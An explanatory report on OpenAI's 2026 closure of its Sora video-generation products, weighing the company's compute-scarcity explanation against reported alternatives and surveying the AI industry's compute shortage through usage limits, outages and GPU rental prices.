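# Why OpenAI Closed Sora: Scarce Computing Capacity and the Cost of AI Video

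## What was Sora, and what did OpenAI close?

Sora was a text-to-video model, a program that turned a written description into a short video. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, previewed it in February 2024 and released it to paying customers that December. In September 2025 it launched a social app built around a second version, Sora 2. Just under six months later, on 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The company and much of the press linked the decision to growing demand for computing capacity.

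By then the name Sora covered a series of models, a website, a phone app and a service that other companies could build on. OpenAI closed these on different dates and continued some of the research.

### Compute, training and inference

In the AI industry, "compute" means processing time on AI chips, most of which are GPUs (graphics processing units). Chip makers first designed GPUs to draw images in computer games, but they also suit AI because they do a very large number of small calculations at the same time. Companies rent compute and compare jobs in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so eight GPUs running for three hours use 24 GPU-hours. The unit is rough because a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one.

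A model like Sora uses compute in two ways. Training is the one-off computation that produces the model. The developer feeds it a vast number of videos and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it can produce convincing video of its own. Inference is the computation the finished model uses each time it makes a clip. The amount of computation used in training doesn't depend on how many people later use the model, but inference grows with use, so twice as many clips of the same length and quality take roughly twice the GPU-hours.

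A company with a limited number of chips has to divide them between training and inference, and then among its products. Closing a product frees its inference compute as soon as people stop making requests, but it frees training compute only if the company also gives up developing the next model.

An application programming interface (API) is the paid connection through which another company's software sends requests to a model and receives the results. A video-editing firm that offered Sora clips inside its own program bought them through OpenAI's API, whereas someone who typed a description into the Sora app was using OpenAI's own product.

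### From preview to social app

OpenAI first showed Sora on 15 February 2024, when it published sample clips and said the model could make videos up to a minute long. For most of that year, OpenAI gave access only to testers, who looked for ways the model could be misused, and to a small group of artists and filmmakers.

OpenAI released Sora to the public on 9 December 2024, in a new version called Sora Turbo. According to OpenAI's announcement post, *Sora is here* (2024), Sora Turbo was much faster than the February model. Clips were silent and could now last up to 20 seconds. Users could choose a widescreen, vertical or square picture at up to 1080p (1,080 rows of pixels), and could upload their own images or footage to extend or blend.

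Sora came with two ChatGPT subscription plans, Plus and Pro. Plus, the cheaper plan, allowed up to 50 videos a month at 480p, or fewer at 720p, so OpenAI was already rationing video. Pro gave ten times as much use, with higher resolutions and longer clips. OpenAI did not offer Sora on its business and education plans, to anyone under 18, or in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. It admitted in the same post that the model often got physics wrong, and that the company was "still working to make the technology affordable for everyone."

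OpenAI followed with Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes a model that generates speech and sound effects in time with the picture and follows the laws of physics more closely than earlier video models. Those models tended to produce what the user asked for even when it was physically impossible, so a missed basketball shot might jump through the air into the hoop. In Sora 2, the ball would bounce off the backboard. The Sora team saw video generation as more than entertainment. It regarded the technology as a step towards "world simulation", meaning models that can predict how a physical scene will unfold, including when something fails.

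The larger change was the app, a social network for the iPhone in which every video came from the model. People scrolled through a feed, remixed one another's clips, and used a feature called characters to put themselves into a scene after making a short recording of their face and voice. A typical clip ran for about 10 seconds. OpenAI first opened the app by invitation to users in the United States and Canada, and released an Android version later in the autumn.

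Sora 2 was free at first, although every video used GPU time. At launch, OpenAI promised "generous limits to start" but warned that these depended on available compute. ChatGPT Pro subscribers could also use Sora 2 Pro, an experimental, higher-quality model, on the Sora website. The team wrote that its only current plan for making money was to eventually let users pay for an extra video when demand exceeded available compute.

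OpenAI also offered Sora 2 to developers, in standard and Pro versions, through its Videos API. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora its powerful AI video app*, the company was still releasing regular updates in the week of the closure. The app had reached the top of Apple's download chart soon after launch, but its popularity had faded by the new year.

### What ended, and when

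On 24 March, OpenAI wrote on social media that it was "saying goodbye to the Sora app" and would explain later how people could keep their videos (AP, 2026). Employees heard about the changes at a meeting the same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI had said it would close the app, the website and the API, but had not yet said when.

OpenAI later set dates for closing Sora in two stages. The app and website closed first, on 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's help page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. That was 33 days after the announcement. The website had also generated still images, as The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* pointed out, so its users lost that function too. OpenAI continued to offer image models to developers.

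OpenAI urged users to export their clips soon, because it would later delete everything connected with their use of Sora. It did not promise a final export period after the closing date. People who had bought credits for extra videos could spend what was left on Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software.

The API lasted five months longer, until 24 September 2026, probably more because of OpenAI's notice policy than any wish to keep selling video. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retirement notices for developers, commits the company to at least six months' warning before it withdraws a generally available model. OpenAI notified Sora's developers on 24 March, exactly six months before the shutdown. Businesses that had built Sora into their own software needed that time to find another supplier.

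When OpenAI retires a model, it normally recommends a newer one. For example, it told developers who used its old image generators, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, which of its current image models to adopt. It listed no replacement for the Videos API or any of the Sora 2 models because it was giving up the sale of generated video. Developers who used them had to look elsewhere.

OpenAI also dropped a plan, announced in February 2025, to let people make Sora clips in ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, the Sora team later proposed training a new model for this purpose, possibly as an alternative to the separate app. OpenAI considered the high cost of training another video model and cancelled video generation altogether.

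Accounts differ on how far this plan had got. The Keyword's *OpenAI shuts down Sora killing Disney deal* reported that ChatGPT would "also stop generating video", which implies that it already did. The DeepLearning.AI account is more specific, and OpenAI's help page mentions only the website, the app and the API, so ChatGPT video was more likely a plan OpenAI abandoned than a feature it shut down. That would also explain why the ChatGPT feature has no closing date of its own. Closing the app and the API ended the inference used to generate customers' clips, while dropping the ChatGPT model still saved the compute needed for a new round of training and for whatever inference ChatGPT's much larger audience would have required.

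The closure also ended an agreement between OpenAI and Disney, announced three months earlier. In December 2025 Disney had agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for three years, so that people could put them into Sora videos, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. It also planned to show some of the clips on its streaming service, Disney+, and to use Sora in marketing and in preparing its own productions, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership* reported that Disney then left the agreement and dropped the investment. One unnamed person familiar with the matter told Axios that no money had changed hands, and neither company is known to have contradicted this. The $1 billion was to buy Disney a stake in OpenAI as a whole, so it counts as fundraising, not Sora revenue. Disney spoke politely of the experience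 in its public statement and said it would continue working with other AI platforms.

### What continued

OpenAI did not disband the Sora team in March. A spokesperson told CBS News, in *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, that the researchers would continue with "world simulation research to advance robotics", to help people with real-world, physical tasks. A model that can show what happens when a ball strikes a backboard has learned something about how objects move, and a robot could use a similar model to predict the likely result of an action before trying it. The Sora team had described its work in these terms since the first release, so OpenAI did not invent the robotics plan to justify the closure.

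The closure did not end OpenAI's spending on this kind of research, since world simulation also needs training compute. The spokesperson's statement did not include the number of chips or people that would stay on it. The team's leader, Bill Peebles, who had run Sora, announced on 17 April 2026 that he was leaving the company, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). The app closed nine days later.

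Sora may yet return under another owner. A developer that withdraws a model from sale can keep the weights and run them again later. In October 2026 the technology news site The Information reported, in *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, that OpenAI was looking for a way to bring the model back. The plan involves a startup that makes AI video for filmmakers. Its founders are Peebles, the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of the file-storage company Dropbox, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. The startup would adapt Sora and sell software or services based on it, and OpenAI would receive shares in return.

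When the report appeared on 13 October, the two sides had not settled whether the startup would get the model's weights, which AI developers usually guard closely, and neither had commented publicly. This could matter a good deal for OpenAI's supply of chips, because with its own copy of the weights the startup could run Sora on compute it rented itself. If it only had access to a model on OpenAI's servers, it would use the same stock of GPUs as ChatGPT.

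## Why did OpenAI say it closed Sora, and what else was reported?

OpenAI mentioned compute only briefly when it first explained the closure. Its executives said much more about it in interviews over the following weeks, while reporters published details from inside the company, mostly without naming their sources. In both sets of accounts, OpenAI wanted Sora's chips for other work, but the two give quite different impressions of how well Sora was doing.

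### What OpenAI said on the record

OpenAI's statement of 24 March was two sentences long. In the first, spokesperson Kayla Wood said that OpenAI had decided to discontinue Sora in the app and the API, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*. In the second, OpenAI said that the research team would continue to work on world simulation for robotics "as we focus and compute demand grows", in the version printed in TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*. Read literally, this links compute to the team's next task, not to the closure. The statement contained no figure for Sora's compute and nothing about money, users or copyright.

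OpenAI gave a blunter explanation five days later. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), quoted a spokeswoman who said the company was ruthless about putting compute where it would create the most long-term economic value, and who named businesses and developers as the customers who would benefit. A free app for making short videos was unlikely to do well by that standard.

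Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, explained the reasoning at more length on the Big Technology Podcast on 1 April. Kantrowitz published an edited transcript, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Brockman said OpenAI had ranked the things it might build, with a personal assistant that knows its user and an AI that can solve hard problems at the top. Creative expression and entertainment ranked lower, and he said OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for the top two.

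Brockman also argued that the Sora models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, the language models behind ChatGPT. A GPT model builds its answer one small piece at a time, whereas Sora starts from random noise and refines a whole clip over many passes. OpenAI's voice and image features use the GPT architecture, so the company can develop them together with its main models. Sora needed a separate line of development, which Brockman thought was very hard to sustain while compute was limited.

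The decision rested on a belief that text models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Brockman described as AI able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer. As evidence of the models' rapid improvement, he mentioned a physicist who had been working on a problem for some time and got a solution from OpenAI's model in 12 hours. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting so heavily on text, Brockman said, "Absolutely, yes," but added that a company has to choose. He presented the decision as a matter of timing and did not say video was unimportant.

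He also said OpenAI would keep investing in image generation because it was very popular in ChatGPT and ran on the GPT architecture. Like Sora, an image generator is a creative tool that people can also use to make fakes or copy protected characters, but Sora lacked both the large audience and the shared technology.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave his first interview about the closure to the podcast Mostly Human, which released it on 2 April. "It's always about compute," he said, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. He compared the decision with one OpenAI made around the time of GPT-3, an early language model, when it closed several projects that were working well, including robotics, to concentrate on language. Altman said that three or six months earlier he had not expected to face such a choice again, but that the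 next generation of models and the agents they could power (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had changed this.

Altman said OpenAI had concentrated its compute, researchers and effort on GPT-3, and now needed to concentrate "our compute and our product capacity". He wanted staff as well as chips back from these projects, and closing Sora would free engineers and managers even if OpenAI had GPUs to spare.

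In autumn 2025, people were asking why OpenAI gave scarce GPUs to Sora at all. Altman answered in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with two partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He bet that models of the physical world would matter more to AGI than people thought. He also wanted to show the public what video models would soon be able to do, and thought there should be some fun along the way. But he said OpenAI would not put "tons of compute" into Sora, at least as a share of its total, and that research nearly always came before products when chips ran short.

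By that rule, there was never a strong case for giving the Sora app OpenAI's chips. The best argument for it was the research value that Altman saw in it, but by April Brockman was describing this research as a separate branch that OpenAI would continue only for robotics. The two men may still have agreed about the science, as Altman was talking about what video models might eventually contribute and Brockman about what OpenAI had the resources to do that year.

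They appeared together on the podcast Core Memory on 21 April, in the episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). Brockman repeated that Sora's model was separate from the GPT series. He also said that creative expression, though important, did not fit the core products OpenAI wanted to deliver in the next 3 to 12 months, according to *OpenAI Founders Podcast* (Jeff, 2026), a summary on the software company Epsilla's blog.

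Altman mostly discussed how OpenAI makes such choices. He credited Brockman with asking, whenever Altman wanted to do more, whether this was the most important thing. In remarks quoted in The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*, he also described OpenAI's business as renting or buying compute and reselling it at a margin. In a business like that, the cost of a product includes its opportunity cost, the value of the best other use for the same compute. A Sora clip could cover its running cost and still be a poor use of GPU time if a software company would pay more for that time.

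In July, Altman said on the podcast Relentless that Sora "would have been super successful" and that OpenAI cut it to free compute for coding, according to *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026). He also admitted that OpenAI had "badly undershot" its need for compute because nervousness about the financial markets had led him to invest too little.

OpenAI's public accounts consistently cite compute, and each adds something to the last. But they all come from the company itself, and a chip shortage is a flattering reason to close a product because it implies that customers want more than the company can supply. It also supports the case for building data centers. Heath (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, in the week of the closure, that Altman had just reorganised OpenAI so that he could spend more time raising money and building data centers. Nobody can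 test Altman's claim that Sora would have succeeded, and journalists who looked into its record found little sign that it would have.

### The Wall Street Journal's account

In an investigation published on 29 March, Jin and Toonkel reported that OpenAI was weeks away from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and needed to free compute for the coding and business products that would run on it. Sora was using far too many chips, was not profitable, and had stopped growing by the end of 2025.

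According to Heath, Altman had told staff that week that OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud. Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model, which the developer then improves by having it practise on problems and adjusting how it behaves. So the largest new need that Jin and Toonkel described was probably for inference, to run Spud for paying customers once it was ready.

Cancelling the ChatGPT video model was a separate saving. Jin and Toonkel wrote that the Sora team was about to start training it, and that video models are far more expensive to create than language models because they have to process entire moving scenes. Cancelling the training run may have freed chips sooner than closing the app did. OpenAI could reassign the chips intended for the run immediately, while customers kept using GPUs to make clips until the app and the API shut down.

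According to the same article, OpenAI at first planned to keep selling video through ChatGPT, so it seems to have decided separately to close the app and to give up video altogether. The app's weak performance might be enough to explain the first decision. The second is harder to explain by a lack of users, since ChatGPT already had the audience that the Sora app had lost. The cost of the new model and the demand for chips elsewhere explain that decision better.

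Jin and Toonkel also described an internal dashboard that showed OpenAI's researchers how many chips each group had. Some were surprised by how much compute the Sora team received, given that video tools made little money and did nothing to improve the language models. The Journal's first report, on 24 March, gave a slightly different reason. According to the passage quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is killing its Sora video generator*, employees' doubts began around the app's launch, because there was no clear evidence that people wanted it. In both accounts, people at OpenAI questioned Sora's share of the chips well before March 2026.

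The investigation does not give the size of that share. Altman had said in the autumn that it would be a small fraction of OpenAI's chips. He and the surprised researchers could both have been right, because a small fraction of a very large stock of GPUs can still look excessive for a product that earns little.

Sora's world simulation team, led by Aditya Ramesh, also worked apart from the core researchers who built ChatGPT's language models. The project was so closely guarded that some former employees called it a startup within a startup. This fits Brockman's description of a separate branch, and it probably made Sora easier to close without disturbing the models that ChatGPT depended on.

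Jin and Toonkel attributed some of their details to people familiar with the matter, including an estimate that Sora was losing about $1 million a day. They stated others as fact without giving a source, including the need to free chips for Spud's products and the cancelled training run. Their account fits the spokeswoman's comments in the same article and Heath's newsletter, published four days earlier after a visit to OpenAI's headquarters. Heath wrote that every chip used for Sora clips was one that OpenAI could not use for Codex and its business products.

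Both accounts suggest that much of the company was still making plans for Sora when its leaders closed it. According to Heath, OpenAI had updated Sora's content policies only a day or so before. It was also testing a version for businesses, which Disney expected to introduce as early as that spring. Altman told Mostly Human that he had warned Disney's former and current chief executives, but Jin and Toonkel reported that many other Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the announcement. The haste suggests that OpenAI's leaders had changed their priorities, although Jin and Toonkel also wrote that the company had already been looking for ways to pull back from Sora.

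### Other explanations

Reporters and commentators gave several other reasons for the closure. Some could have led OpenAI to close Sora even if it had enough chips. The rest only explain why Sora was a low priority when OpenAI allocated the chips it had.

Declining use is the best-documented explanation. Jin and Toonkel cited data showing that the number of users had fallen by more than half from its peak. On the day OpenAI announced the closure, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says it’s pulling the plug on Sora* (2026) linked it to declining interest. Companies often close unpopular apps, so declining use could by itself explain why OpenAI closed the app. It also makes the compute explanation a little weaker, because closing Sora in March 2026 must have freed less inference compute than closing it at its peak would have, though lower use did not reduce the compute saved by not training the next model.

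There is much less evidence that stronger rival video models drove OpenAI out. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* described Sora as "once state-of-the-art", which implies that other models had overtaken it. But Jin and Toonkel mentioned no competing video model. The rival products they discussed were Google's Gemini, a general assistant, and Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. Brockman called the Sora models "incredible" while explaining why OpenAI was giving them up. If competitors had moved ahead, OpenAI would have needed another expensive training run to catch up, so this explanation also depends on compute.

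Sora had also caused trouble over copyright and deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people). The Motion Picture Association, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the actor Bryan Cranston were among those who objected, according to TheWrap, and Altman responded by changing the copyright controls. Users made clips of Martin Luther King Jr. until his estate complained and OpenAI removed his likeness. Some employees had worried about safety before the launch. One critic quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre argued that Sora had made it normal to be unsure whether a video was real, and that the effects would outlast the app.

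These disputes made Sora less valuable. Heath reported that OpenAI had "hit many brick walls" in trying to get content deals for it, and without such deals users could legally put fewer famous characters in their clips. Copyright and deepfakes probably counted against Sora when OpenAI compared it with other products, but none of the reporting shows that they forced the closure. OpenAI also did not act like a company escaping a legal danger. It had a license from Disney, was still revising its content rules in the final week, left the API running for six more months, and kept its image generator.

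Competition from Anthropic was the main reason OpenAI wanted the chips for other uses. Claude Code had won over many software engineers, and Jin and Toonkel wrote that OpenAI was falling further behind and realised it had to put more resources into tools for work. Heath wrote that employees were under "tremendous pressure" to catch up. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), citing the Journal and its unnamed sources, later reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 as Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses.

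Brockman conceded part of this to Kantrowitz. He said OpenAI's models had done well in programming competitions, but until mid-2025 the company had paid too little attention to the messy code that real engineers work with. He insisted that it had since caught up. Even if he was right, more people using Codex meant more demand for inference. The contest with Anthropic is therefore part of the compute explanation, because it made the GPUs that Sora used more valuable for other work.

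Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, described the same pressure as a problem of attention. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she told staff at a company meeting, according to a Business Insider report quoted in eWeek's *From 1M Downloads to Shutdown*. She did not mention Sora in the quoted sentence, and about seven weeks before the closure she had said on a podcast that the app was "really nailing creation" and hinted at bringing video to ChatGPT. But OpenAI was by then planning to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser in one "superapp", and Sora had no obvious place in it. Even a company with plenty of chips could close a product because it was a distraction. Simo's concern matches what Altman said about product capacity, so OpenAI was probably short of more than compute.

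The planned share listing is the strongest alternative to the compute explanation, because future shareholders would probably ask about a product that lost money whether or not chips were scarce. The Journal's first report, as quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026), called the closure one of several steps to refocus on business and coding before OpenAI sold shares to the public, possibly as soon as the fourth quarter of 2026. According to The Information, OpenAI later filed confidentially for a listing but said it had not decided when to go ahead.

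OpenAI's other cuts support this reading. eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More* reported that in the same period OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout, a shopping feature that users had largely ignored, and described all the changes as preparation for the listing. TechFinitive mentioned reports that OpenAI had also paused an "erotic" version of ChatGPT. Both products probably needed far less compute than video, so a chip shortage is a poor explanation for these cuts.

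However, OpenAI was not short of money. According to TheWrap, it had announced a $110 billion investment in the company the month before, enough to cover a loss of $1 million a day for about 300 years, so the loss alone gave it little reason to close Sora quickly. A stock market listing would still have made executives look harder at what each product earned, and Jin and Toonkel say executives began to do this as the company tightened its spending. That scrutiny would have counted against Sora in any decision about chips as well as in the accounts.

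Altman's remark about addictive features is the weakest explanation for the closure, although it attracted much attention. He told Mostly Human that "before the compute crunch came" OpenAI had discussed putting Sora into ChatGPT, but then realised that this would create incentives to make decisions "to win that we just didn't want to make", as quoted in iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026). Business Today's *I felt terrible…,” said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026) took him to mean that the feature could encourage people to spend too long on it, as social media does. Çelebi (2026), in *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, went further and reported that OpenAI had closed the Sora app to avoid addictive features.

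The quoted words do not support that version, because Altman was talking about ChatGPT. The worry was still reasonable. When the Sora app appeared, the political scientist Jose Marichal told Fortune (2025) that such videos were compelling because they were implausible yet looked real. While OpenAI was developing Sora, Altman made himself use TikTok to learn from it, then deleted it after scrolling for three hours one Saturday. Constantin (2026) told this story in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. The headline also gave addiction as the reason for closing Sora, but the summary published with the article attributed the closure to compute.

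The timing also counts against it. Altman said the discussion of incentives came before the compute crunch, but Simo was still hinting at video in ChatGPT in early February, and the Sora team was about to train a model for it when OpenAI cancelled the run over its cost. The team would have had no reason to prepare that model if OpenAI's leaders had already rejected video in ChatGPT because it might be addictive.

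## How short of compute was the AI industry in early 2026?

On the day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, Axios reported that all the leading AI companies lacked processing power, for research as well as for their products. The shortage was also visible outside OpenAI, in how other companies treated their customers and in what it cost to rent a GPU. But there was less evidence than the press coverage suggests, because many articles on the "compute crunch" that spring repeated a single Wall Street Journal investigation from April.

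### Demand

The most widely quoted sign of rising demand came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to more than 400 models from many companies. OpenRouter measures its volume in tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. Its weekly volume quadrupled between January and March 2026, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, published in late April.

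OpenRouter's own figures roughly agree. Announcing a new round of investment in May, OpenRouter (2026) said that its weekly volume had grown from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens in six months. *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* (Li, 2026) put the volume at 22.7 trillion for the week of 23–29 March. The 5 trillion starting figure is less certain. In early December, *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reported that OpenRouter had just processed more than 1 trillion tokens every day for a week, or more than 7 trillion in total. Measured from that week, volume had only about tripled by late March.

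Agents drove much of this growth. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions through messaging apps and acts on the user's behalf, led OpenRouter's list of top apps that spring, having used 822 billion tokens. Two coding agents, Kilo Code and Claude Code, came next. A chatbot typically reads a question and writes one answer, but an agent works in a loop. It might open a file, change some code, read the result and decide what to do next, and the model usually has to process the record of the job so far at each step. Li reported that Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese AI company Z.ai, said moving from "chatting" to "doing" increased the tokens used per task by a factor of several to dozens.

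But token counts probably exaggerate the growth in computing. Much of what an agent sends repeats its previous request, and a provider can store the processed text and reuse it with little computation. OpenRouter's customers were also moving to cheaper models. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese developers' models had grown from 15% to 52% of the tokens it tracked in the year to April. DeepSeek's models cost an average of $0.30 per million tokens, while Anthropic's cost $7.95. Prices include profit as well as the cost of computation, but the gap is wide enough that four times as many tokens may not have taken four times as many GPU-hours.

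OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the market. Its rankings leave out requests that customers send directly to a model's developer, according to the notes to *AI Model Rankings* (2026). In a funding announcement at the end of March, OpenAI (2026) said that its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. That is about 21.6 trillion a day, nearly as many as OpenRouter handled in a week. It is also two and a half times the 6 billion a minute that The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* gives for October, five months earlier. OpenAI's API traffic grew more slowly than OpenRouter's but from a much higher level, and it is a better guide to the pressure on the industry's chips. Codex had five times as many weekly users as three months earlier.

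OpenAI published those numbers while raising money, so it had a strong incentive to show high demand. Anthropic's revenue is a useful check because customers had to pay for what they used. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue (the past four weeks multiplied by 13) rose from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion in early April. Almost all of it came from software development. Anthropic's supply of chips did not keep up, and customers soon noticed the shortage.

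### Limits and outages

Anthropic first tried an incentive. From 13 to 28 March, it doubled most customers' usage limits except between 8 am and 2 pm US Eastern time on weekdays, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). The offer excluded customers on the enterprise plan.

On 26 March, before the promotion had ended, Anthropic tightened Claude's usage limits for peak hours. Claude's users have one allowance for each five-hour session and another for the week. The session allowance now ran out faster at busy times on the free plan and both paid plans for individuals, Pro and Max, while the weekly allowance stayed the same. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, expected about 7% of users to reach session limits they would not have reached before. He advised them to run heavy background jobs at quieter times, according to The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is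 a Good Problem* (2026).

The design of this policy suggests that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. If it had only wanted to spend less on heavy users, it could have cut their weekly allowance. Moving their work to the evening doesn't reduce the total amount of computation, but it helps a company whose chips are all busy in the morning.

Some of the trouble that spring had other causes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* described heavy users who reached their five-hour limit in 20 minutes. Shihipar thought one likely cause was that Anthropic's stored copies of long conversations were not being found when people resumed them, so the model had to process everything again from scratch, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Anthropic later published a review of why Claude Code had worked badly between 4 March and 20 April. According to *The 14 Day Receipt*, from the newsletter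 The New Guard, one of the three changes responsible was an ordinary bug, and the other two had made the model reason less and write less. Those two saved time or usage, so a shortage of compute may have encouraged them, but Anthropic chose to make them and later reversed them.

Outages are harder to interpret. Anthropic's services were down for an average of about 30 minutes a day in April, according to The Economist. The Decoder, citing the Journal, put the availability of Anthropic's API at 98.95%, or about 15 minutes of downtime a day, against an industry standard of 99.99%, or about nine seconds. The Journal, as quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *Four Horsemen of the AIpocalypse*, reported that David Hsu, the founder of the software company Retool, considered Anthropic's model the best for businesses but switched to OpenAI's because Anthropic "has just been going down all the time".

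The newsletter and Evans both blamed the outages on a lack of capacity. But they were describing the outages in general, and software faults and failed updates also take services offline. The peak-hour limits are therefore better evidence of a shortage than the outages are.

Evans wrote that Anthropic had also invested the least in capacity of all the big AI developers. This was partly deliberate. According to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that temporarily losing some customers was better than overestimating demand and going bankrupt.

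OpenAI was in a better position. On 27 March, three days after it announced the end of Sora, it reset the usage limits of all customers of Codex, its coding tool, so that they could try some new features, PiunikaWeb reported. A company with no spare chips could not have done this, but OpenAI still did not have enough compute to supply everything it wanted to offer. By mid-April it was rationing too, with new daily limits for subscribers on its Plus plan and a new $100-a-month plan for people who wanted more, according to Tech Brew. On 20 April GitHub, the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, stopped accepting new subscriptions to its programming assistant.

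But a company may ration a subscription simply because it set the wrong price. Lennart Heim, who researches the supply of AI chips, told Scientific American that a worker who uses email ten times as much as a colleague costs the provider little more, while using an AI model ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much. A company that charges a flat monthly fee can therefore lose money on its heaviest users, however many chips it has. Heim thought AI companies preferred limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep some access. The companies were also competing for users, which made raising prices risky, according to the Journal article reposted by Jonathan Low (2026).

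Heim added that customers get only part of a company's compute, and mentioned recent reports that roughly 60% went to research and development. AI companies could have served more customers in spring 2026 by doing less research, but none of them wanted to while their rivals were building better models.

### Rental prices

GPU rental prices are more independent evidence, because they depend on what many buyers will pay, including companies that have nothing to do with chatbots. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month about the H100, an Nvidia GPU launched in 2022. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

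Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Most people in the market had expected H100 prices to fall, because Nvidia was delivering large numbers of its newer Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from interest in the market, but other trackers also found that prices were rising. The Economist put the H100's increase at around 30% since November.

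Estimates for Blackwell chips vary more. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) reported a 48% rise in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* reported that starting prices for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 later, a much smaller rise from a higher base. There is no single price for a GPU-hour, because customers who commit to a year usually pay less than those who want a chip today, and large cloud companies charge more than small ones. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated) listed H100 prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour in October 2026, depending on the provider.

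Prices also understate the shortage. SemiAnalysis explains that companies renting out GPUs on demand tend to change their prices rarely, so when demand rises they run out of chips before they charge more. By March its staff found it almost impossible to rent recent Nvidia chips for any length of time. When they looked for 64 older GPUs, a small order by the industry's standards, half the providers they asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

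Part of the price rise came from higher costs. Memory had become much more expensive, server makers raised their prices by even more, and some operators delayed new installations. But SemiAnalysis attributed the rise mainly to demand from agents and from image and video generation. It named Google's image model, Nano Banana, and Seedance, a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Seedance was adding to the demand for compute while OpenAI was giving up video to save it.

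Amazon, the largest cloud company, said that "capacity constraints" had limited its growth, according to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*. In April its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Amazon had nearly sold out of access to Trainium2, its own AI chip, and that customers had already reserved much of Trainium4, which was not due until 2027. Cloud companies like to tell investors that demand is strong, but Amazon was also admitting that it had lost sales. Sarah Friar, finance chief of OpenAI, which buys computing capacity, spoke of "very tough trades" over projects that the company was not pursuing for lack of compute, in remarks quoted by Tunguz.

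### Why supply responded slowly

AI companies had plenty of money to spend on chips, but manufacturers were much more cautious. In The Economist's comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which build most of the large data centers, raised their combined capital spending from $234 billion in 2024 to a planned $677 billion in 2026, an increase of 190%. The 50 or so largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment raised theirs by only 45%, from $153 billion to $223 billion.

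The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its most modern factories were already running at full capacity, and a new one takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to invest about $55 billion in 2026, or a third of its sales, down from around half in 2022. Heim pointed out to Scientific American that a half-empty chip factory is ruinously expensive, so TSMC would not build for demand that might not last. AI companies wanted TSMC to take that risk, although Amodei was reluctant to take a similar one himself.

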